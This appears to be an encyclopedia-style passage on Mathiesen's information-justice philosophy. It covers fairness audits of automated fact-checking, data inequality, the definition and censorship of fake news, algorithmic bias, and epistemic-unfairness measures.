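| South America | 39 | 90 |
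| Africa | 34 | 25 |
| Asia | 87 | 19 |

Asia had slightly more organisations than North America but nearly eight times as many people. The count is rough because it treats a large newsroom and a two-person project alike and does not show which languages they work in. Even so, a system that relies on earlier fact-checks will probably find less about claims that matter in Asia and Africa. Western organisations can check some of these claims, but they may lack the context, and a good reputation does not guarantee accuracy. *The New York Times*, for example, reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and later admitted failings in that coverage.

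#### Giving a verdict

Finally, the system, or a person using it, decides whether the claim is false. The platform may then attach a warning, show the post to fewer people or remove it. If the system misses a false claim, seekers may believe it and subjects may be harmed. In India, rumours on WhatsApp convinced local people that certain individuals were dangerous, and a mob killed those individuals.

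The opposite mistake, acting against a true post, mainly harms its author. Warning labels make readers trust a post less, so if a system wrongly labels one group's posts more often than others', members of that group cannot take part on equal terms. Information seekers are also harmed if the platform removes the post. Research on hate speech, a related problem, has found that automated systems have mistaken statements such as "I am gay" for abuse. The author of such a post is both its source and its subject.

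Platforms might avoid some bias by asking ordinary people to judge claims. One study found that the average verdict of a fairly small, politically balanced crowd closely matched that of professional fact-checkers. The claims were mostly about American politics, however, and a crowd balanced between Democrats and Republicans may know nothing about a dispute in Nigeria. Taking the majority's verdict can also override the judgement of the few people who know the subject.

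### A small worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users post 1,000 false claims about a majority and 100 about a minority. At each of the three stages, the system correctly handles 95% of the surviving claims about the majority but only 80% of those about the minority. A claim must pass through all three stages before the platform acts on it, so the system catches about 86% of the false claims about the majority (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and about 51% of those about the minority (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

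The gap of 15 percentage points at each stage grows to about 35 points by the end. Yet the system catches about 908 of the 1,100 false claims, or 83%, and a company that looked only at this total might be satisfied. Neumann and colleagues recommend a standard measure called equal opportunity, which here would reveal the difference by comparing the share of false claims that the system catches in each group.

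Mathiesen's framework helps auditors decide which groups to compare. Fairness measures work with whatever groups the auditor chooses, and an auditor might naturally sort posts by author. If majority and minority authors had posted these false claims in the same proportions, that comparison would show no gap. The disadvantage appears only when the auditor sorts the posts by the people they describe. A full audit would also sort them by reader and by the person who reported them.

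This is a gain, but it makes audits harder. A platform often does not know its users' ethnicity or religion, and guessing can itself do harm, as when software assigns a gender to transgender people. The labels pose a deeper problem. If the people who prepare the data decide that a rumour among immigrants is not worth checking, a program that ignores the rumour makes no error by that standard, and its error rates will look fair. Neumann and colleagues discuss this kind of bias but do not test it on a working system. In *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023), Neumann and Wolczynski later took up the distributive question of who gains from these tools.

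### Interviews about data in China

In *Framing data inequality as an information justice lens*, Jia, Yan and Du (2026) applied Mathiesen's categories to a wider range of algorithms by interviewing 36 people in China. Twelve helped to design algorithms, twelve used them at work for other purposes, and twelve used them only in daily life. These groups differ from Mathiesen's three roles, since one person could hold all three roles at different times of day.

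The interviews produced examples of three inequalities:

- **Access to data.** One participant's village did not appear in smart-city data until 2020, because it had no sensors. Other participants described incomplete records, or companies that blocked outsiders from collecting data from their websites.
- **Representation in data.** A company that hires college students to hand out questionnaires will hear mostly from young, educated people. Training data also contained stereotypes, such as the idea that men are better suited to medicine.
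- **Control over data.** More than half of the participants had experiences of this kind. Apps demanded access to things like their contacts and refused to work without it, and some appeared to track people across platforms.

Jia and colleagues treat unequal access and control as failures of iParticipatory justice, since people become data points under rules they did not make. They treat unequal representation as a failure of iRecognitional justice. They leave iDistributive justice aside because they see it as concerning information rather than data.

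The match with iRecognitional justice is convincing, but the other matches are looser. A village without sensors may lose public services that rely on the data, and its residents might reasonably call this a problem of distribution. A company that cannot copy a competitor's data has suffered no obvious injustice. Surveillance is the hardest case. If an app compiles an accurate record of someone's life, the complaint is mainly about privacy and partly about having a say, but not about misrepresentation. Mathiesen defends privacy elsewhere, for tribes and for children, but none of her three kinds of justice, as she defines them, clearly covers the wrong of making such a record.

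The sample also limits the study's conclusions. Thirty of the 36 participants were under 30 and only two were over 45. Eight of the twelve everyday users were college students, and all but one of the designers were engineers or data scientists. The researchers recruited people online and through other participants. They also took their three categories from earlier work before they coded the interviews, so it is not surprising that they found examples of all three. The study is useful for describing the forms each inequality takes, but readers cannot use it to estimate how common they are in China.

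Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no principles for designing algorithms and do not examine the role of the state. The second omission matters in China, where six of their participants were government officials. Akbari observes in *The politics of data justice* that those who propose participation as a remedy for unjust uses of data have said little about what it could mean under authoritarian rule.

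### When the kinds of justice conflict

Applying the framework to algorithms also changes its standard. Equal opportunity, the measure in the worked example, requires the system to serve both groups equally well. The platform could satisfy it without helping anyone, by catching only 51% of false claims about the majority too. Mathiesen's standard for access is sufficiency. If that standard were extended to fact-checking, reducing the majority's protection would not help the platform meet it, but some inequality might be permitted as long as everyone had adequate protection. Auditors would then have to decide how much protection is adequate, which Mathiesen's definition does not specify.

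She also does not rank the three kinds of justice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the platform makes its system more likely to flag posts about the minority. The system catches 20 more false claims, but it also puts warnings on 30 true posts, most of them by members of the minority writing about their own lives. The change improves iRecognitional justice and damages iParticipatory justice for the same people. Whether the platform should make this trade-off cannot be determined from error rates, even though they can measure it precisely.

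Mathiesen faces the same difficulty with rights, which she says people must exercise in light of one another. Her account of public reason suggests that the platform should put the choice to the people affected, and iParticipatory justice already gives them a claim to share in such decisions. This is probably her best answer. But members of the minority may well disagree with one another, and a platform that has ignored their reports would first have to start listening to them.

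## Northeastern: fake news, biased data and present work

In early 2015 Mathiesen was an assistant professor at the University of Arizona. By April 2019, when Northeastern University in Boston announced that year's Information Ethics Roundtable, she was an associate professor there. The phrase "fake news" became widely used after the American presidential election of November 2016, and the Collins Dictionary made it word of the year for 2017. Mathiesen published two pieces on the subject in 2019. The one she wrote with Fallis is about what fake news is, and the other is about whether a state may censor it.

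### Counterfeit news

Around the time of the 2016 election, a group of teenagers in Macedonia spread invented stories about American politics, including one that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. They said they did it for the money, because American readers clicked on such stories in large numbers. Careful newspapers also print things that turn out to be false, so being false is not enough to make a story fake news.

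In "Fake News Is Counterfeit News", Fallis and Mathiesen count a story as genuine news exactly when it has come through the normal process of modern journalism, with its trained reporters, fact checkers and editors. A story is counterfeit exactly when it has not come through that process but somebody presents it as if it had, with both an intention and a propensity to deceive. They require a propensity because a fake with little chance of fooling anyone, such as the Monopoly money a child tries to buy sweets with, hardly seems to be a counterfeit.

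Fallis and Mathiesen prefer to compare fake news to a cheap copy of a Swiss Army knife rather than to forged money. A dollar bill is valuable because people collectively treat it as valuable, whereas a news report is valuable to its readers because somebody gathered and checked the evidence, whether or not anyone appreciates this. The copied knife relies on the real maker's reputation for quality. Buyers can recognise the real knife by its appearance without knowing how the factory works, and the forger copies that appearance.

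Suppose two misinformed managers tell a reporter that a factory will close, and her editor and fact checker approve the story she writes. The story is false, but it is genuine news. An article in the satirical paper *The Onion* is invented and looks like a news report, but its writers do not mean to deceive anyone, so it is neither genuine nor counterfeit news. A reviewer suggested to Fallis and Mathiesen that satire would not be effective if it fooled nobody. They answered that it is not clear satirists must aim to fool anyone.

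The definition also covers stories that happen to be true. If a website invents a report that a senator took bribes, and by coincidence he did, the report is still counterfeit. Its readers have a true belief but not knowledge, because their reason for believing the report has nothing to do with the bribes. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier. The usual example is someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

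A story can also change its status. A rumour that a conspiracy theorist posts under his own name is neither genuine nor counterfeit news. It becomes counterfeit when a Macedonian teenager republishes it on a fraudulent website, and it could become genuine if a *New York Times* journalist then investigated, verified and republished it.

Fallis and Mathiesen want a narrow definition of fake news because they are interested in what happens to institutions. Most people cannot check for themselves what a foreign government did last week, so they rely on journalism, much as they rely on science. Counterfeit news misleads some readers and causes others to lose faith in real news.

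### Whether fake news requires an intention to deceive

In *What's New about Fake News?*, Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken (2019) offer a rival definition that doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive. They define fake news as the broad spread of stories that the people spreading them treat as products of standard journalistic practices, when they are not. By this definition, an *Onion* joke would seem to become fake news if enough people mistook it for a report and passed it on. Fallis and Mathiesen think such an accident is not enough. They say that if nobody intends a story to look like genuine news, some mechanism must at least reinforce the appearance. They have in mind something like the king snake's unintended resemblance to a coral snake.

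This concession creates a difficulty for their account, since a story that resembles news only because such a mechanism favours the resemblance does not meet the condition of intention as they state it. They could loosen the condition, which would bring them closer to Pepp and colleagues, or decline to call such stories counterfeit.

Oswald (2024), in *Fake news & bad science journalism*, goes further and argues that bad faith should play no part in a theory of fake news. The debate mostly consists of testing definitions against examples, which Oswald thinks cannot settle the matter because each side denies that the other's examples are fake news. Oswald starts from the reasons people worry about fake news. It tends to give its audience faulty beliefs, distract public debate from things that matter and erode trust. Oswald argues that a news story that carries these risks should count as fake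 news unless there is a principled reason to exclude it.

Oswald then applies this test to science reporting. In 2023 Itzhak Khait and colleagues published a study in *Cell* showing that tobacco and tomato plants give off ultrasonic sounds when they are short of water or someone cuts their stems. They tentatively suggested that air bubbles collapsing inside the plants caused the sounds. Many news outlets reported that plants scream or cry for help, and mentioned the bubbles late in the article or not at all. The journalists were apparently sincere, but readers could still conclude that plants have minds, and a possible debate about using the sounds to time irrigation could turn into one about whether vegetables suffer. Oswald makes the same argument about reporters who, for the sake of balance, gave a few dissenters as much weight as the mass of climate scientists.

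The climate example is the stronger of the two. Oswald admits that the plant stories do not damage trust in the usual ways, but suggests that they may make scientists wary of talking to journalists. Oswald also accepts that the argument removes the distinction between fake news and bad journalism in general.

Fallis and Mathiesen have a principled reason for keeping that distinction, since the two problems need different remedies. Forgers and a badly run central bank can both destroy confidence in a currency, but arresting forgers does not fix the bank. Similarly, a newspaper can improve its science coverage by training its reporters, but that training will not stop a teenager in Macedonia from imitating the newspaper. Oswald's argument does show, however, that counterfeits are only part of what makes the news unreliable, and perhaps not the larger part.

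### Whether to keep the phrase

Other critics object to the term "fake news" itself. In *Fake News, Conceptual Engineering, and Linguistic Resistance*, Habgood-Coote defends three earlier claims: that the term has no stable public meaning, that it is unnecessary, and that it is a vehicle for propaganda. The journalist Craig Silverman, who popularised the recent use of the phrase, applied it in 2014 to a website that had reported an Ebola quarantine in Purdon, Texas. He later explained that he meant completely false stories that people spread for profit. But the second sentence of the Purdon article, about where the town is and which hospital treated two Ebola patients, was nearly all true. Since then people have used the phrase for satire, doctored photographs and ordinary bias, and experts do not agree on a meaning that everyone else could adopt.

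Fallis and Mathiesen thought they had already answered Habgood-Coote's doubts about the usefulness of the term "fake news", because their definition fits intuitions about cases and explains why this kind of story is dangerous. That is a fair answer to the charge that the term refers to nothing definite. It does much less to address the term's use as propaganda, since a definition in a philosophy journal will not change what a politician means when he shouts the phrase at a reporter. One could accept their whole analysis but replace "fake news" with "counterfeit news", which is already part of their vocabulary. Habgood-Coote sees little reason to add a term where the language already has one, but "counterfeit news" would convey a disguise as journalism, which "hoax" and "disinformation" do not imply.

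Coady (2019), in *The Trouble With 'Fake News'*, argues that the phrase "fake news" threatens democracy, rather than the stories it describes. He compares it to "heresy", a label powerful institutions use to police opinion. Malaysia had banned any news that was "wholly or partly false", with a penalty of up to six years in prison, and Brazil's Federal Police had announced a special group to identify and punish people who created fake news during an election. The *Washington Post* reported on an anonymous organisation that had listed more than 200 supposed fake news sites, including well-known left-wing and libertarian ones.

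Coady doubts that any definition of the phrase will do, though on Fallis and Mathiesen's definition the Malaysian law plainly went too far, because it would punish honest mistakes. He criticises a definition by a group of social scientists and legal scholars, including Cass Sunstein, which, like Fallis and Mathiesen's, contrasts fake news with the media's editorial process and intent. He asks what these norms are supposed to be. Judith Miller of *The New York Times*, who published false claims about Iraqi weapons, said that her job was to tell readers what the government thought, not to assess it. Coady considers such indifference to the truth at least as bad as lying.

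Fallis and Mathiesen can agree with Coady about Miller. They use "genuine" to describe a story's origin, not its quality, just as a genuine Swiss Army knife may have a blunt blade. Coady's objection is stronger against anyone who would turn the definition into law. A court would have to decide which outlets follow the standard process, and a large newspaper with a fact-checking department could prove this much more easily than two people running an independent site.

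### Censoring counterfeits

Mathiesen nevertheless makes a moral case for censoring fake news in her chapter of *Media Ethics, Free Speech, and the Requirements of Democracy*, edited by Fox and Saunders (2019). The publisher's contents list gives the chapter's title as "The Real Story about Fake News", but the University of Arizona's record gives it as *Fake news and the limits of freedom of speech*.

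According to Win-chiat Lee's review of the book, she examines three moral grounds for freedom of expression: autonomy, utility and democracy. She argues that fake news serves no legitimate interest of the speaker, the audience or society on any of these grounds. For example, voters who rely on the story about the Pope are not making up their own minds in any sense worth protecting, because somebody has tricked them about where it came from. The story does not help them choose a president either. People can argue against a false opinion without anyone presenting it as a news report, so fake news is not needed even if, as a follower of John Stuart Mill might say, false opinions are useful because they force people to defend true ones.

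Lee (2019), in *Media Ethics, Free Speech, and the Requirements of Democracy*, accepts Mathiesen's conclusion but finds it less controversial than it sounds. The law already restricts false advertising, false medical information, false corporate disclosures and libel, and few people object. Lee thinks Mathiesen needs to explain why people are more reluctant to censor falsehoods that involve political interests.

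One plausible explanation is that a government has no particular stake in whether a face cream works, but a large stake in what voters believe about the government. Coady's examples support this, as does Mathiesen's earlier work, in which she condemned states that filter the Internet for violating the right to communicate. She can consistently hold that those filters blocked real speech and that counterfeit news has no claim to the same protection. But the governments she criticised could describe whatever they blocked as fake news. Even if counterfeit stories deserve no protection, a supporter of censorship still has to show that officials would remove only those stories.

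Brown (2023) later defended such laws directly in *Free Speech and the Legal Prohibition of Fake News*. Brown argues that fake news disrupts the public's beneficial dependence on journalists, and that prohibiting it enhances personal autonomy. Brown considers these strong reasons for a ban, though other considerations could outweigh them. The first reason is close to Fallis and Mathiesen's concern for institutions.

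### Machine learning and biased data

Mathiesen led the 2019 Roundtable, "Justice and Fairness in Data Use and Machine Learning", which brought together 60 scholars and community members. Organisations were already using machine learning to help grant parole and select job candidates. Because programs learn from past decisions, they can repeat past patterns such as higher rates of imprisonment among people of colour and more frequent hiring of men. Mathiesen told Northeastern University that "data is biased" because it comes from human beings.

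She was more hopeful about the method, saying that "in principle, it could be much more objective". She said a program could find the factors that matter most to a decision, "instead of just stuff we think is relevant", and could consider more details of each person's situation than a human can.

The two remarks are compatible, and the words "in principle" matter. A prisoner's manner at a hearing may sway a parole board even if it predicts nothing, and a program could ignore it. But a program can find only what is relevant to the outcome its data record. If it learns to predict who will be arrested again, and the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, living in the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood will be a relevant factor. The program may predict arrests accurately and still be unfair to people who are no more likely than others to commit crimes.

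Mathiesen was speaking about decisions and the data behind them, as most people working on algorithmic fairness did at the time. More recent research also asks whether a system treats people properly as knowers. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to put numbers on epistemic injustice, which standard fairness measures do not capture. They compare an ideal condition, I\*, with the actual condition, I, and call the size of the gap between them the epistemic deficit:

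Δ = |I\* − I|

Testimonial injustice is measured against an ideal in which people receive as much credibility as their reliability deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users from two communities report abusive posts, and that 90% of the reports from each community are accurate. The platform's software gives the first community's reports a credibility of 0.9 and the second's only 0.6, so the second community has a credibility deficit of 0.3 and the first has none. If paid moderators later find the abuse that the software ignored, the platform's final decisions may be equally accurate for both communities. An audit of error rates would then find no problem, although the platform still discounts the second community's reports.

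Quaresmini and colleagues also examine how deficits are distributed among people. Ten people with a deficit of 0.05 each have the same total deficit as one person with a deficit of 0.5, but the second case is closer to excluding someone. They therefore borrow indices that economists use to measure inequality in resources. They apply these to goods such as credibility and to the opportunities that a system's outputs give people. They track the results over time in a simulation of a recommender system that influences its users' opinions.

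Their measure depends on somebody knowing how reliable people are. This is possible for reports of abuse that a moderator can check, but much harder for a patient's account of pain. The formula also gives the same result for too much credibility as for too little. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that excess credibility for dominant users can cause deficits for others, since attention is scarce, and leave this for future work. They present the approach as a deliberate simplification, because epistemic injustice is a wrong in how people treat one another and not merely an uneven distribution. Their work does not refute Mathiesen's hope for more objective decisions, but it means that a system could make accurate decisions, with equal accuracy for every group, while still wronging the people it ignored.

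### Later remarks on AI

Mathiesen has also commented on how governments use and regulate AI. After a report that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents had secretly searched driver's licence photographs with facial recognition software, she told Northeastern University that the practice was "damaging" to all citizens. She worried especially that law enforcement would unfairly target minorities. According to the university, she also warned that errors in such software can lead to misidentification and false arrests. More accurate software would address only part of her complaint, because the searches would still be secret.

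In January 2020 Mathiesen criticised the American government for staying out of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a project of the G7 group of leading economies. US officials thought the plan was too bureaucratic and could hold back American companies. In Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence* (2020), she replied that the G7 had no power to impose rules on American industry, so joining its discussions and research would not put the country behind. She added that the country could fall behind by staying out, because consumers might turn against products such as facial recognition if nobody dealt with the threat to privacy. She wanted the United States to help decide how to balance privacy, security and possible harm against the benefits of new inventions, and to build in consumer protections before the products came out.

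Her reply is convincing about the G7's legal powers, though a country that helps write recommendations may later face pressure to follow them. She made all of these remarks in interviews with her university's news service, and they are much less developed than her published arguments about rights.

### Present work

Mathiesen is still an associate professor at Northeastern, where she teaches a course called Information Ethics. It covers justice and the public good at every stage from the creation of information to its use. Students read about theories of justice and human rights, utilitarianism, and principlism, the approach she adopted in her 2015 overview of the field.

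She is also writing a book, *Informational Justice*, which Northeastern University still listed as in progress in August 2026. In it she asks whether people have a right to know and, if so, what it covers and what duties it places on governments, on other citizens and on the people who hold it. The duties of the right-holders themselves are a new emphasis, because her earlier defence of access was mostly about what states must provide. She also asks whether freedom of expression is enough for marginalised groups to take a full part in public discussion, and how to include them if it is not.

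Another of its questions is whether people have rights to control how others depict them, and how such rights fit with others' rights to communicate. Mathiesen has already defended a tribe's control over records of its ceremonies, but a general right would cover many more cases. For example, a politician could invoke it against an unflattering biography, or a former prisoner against a newspaper archive that accurately reports an old conviction.
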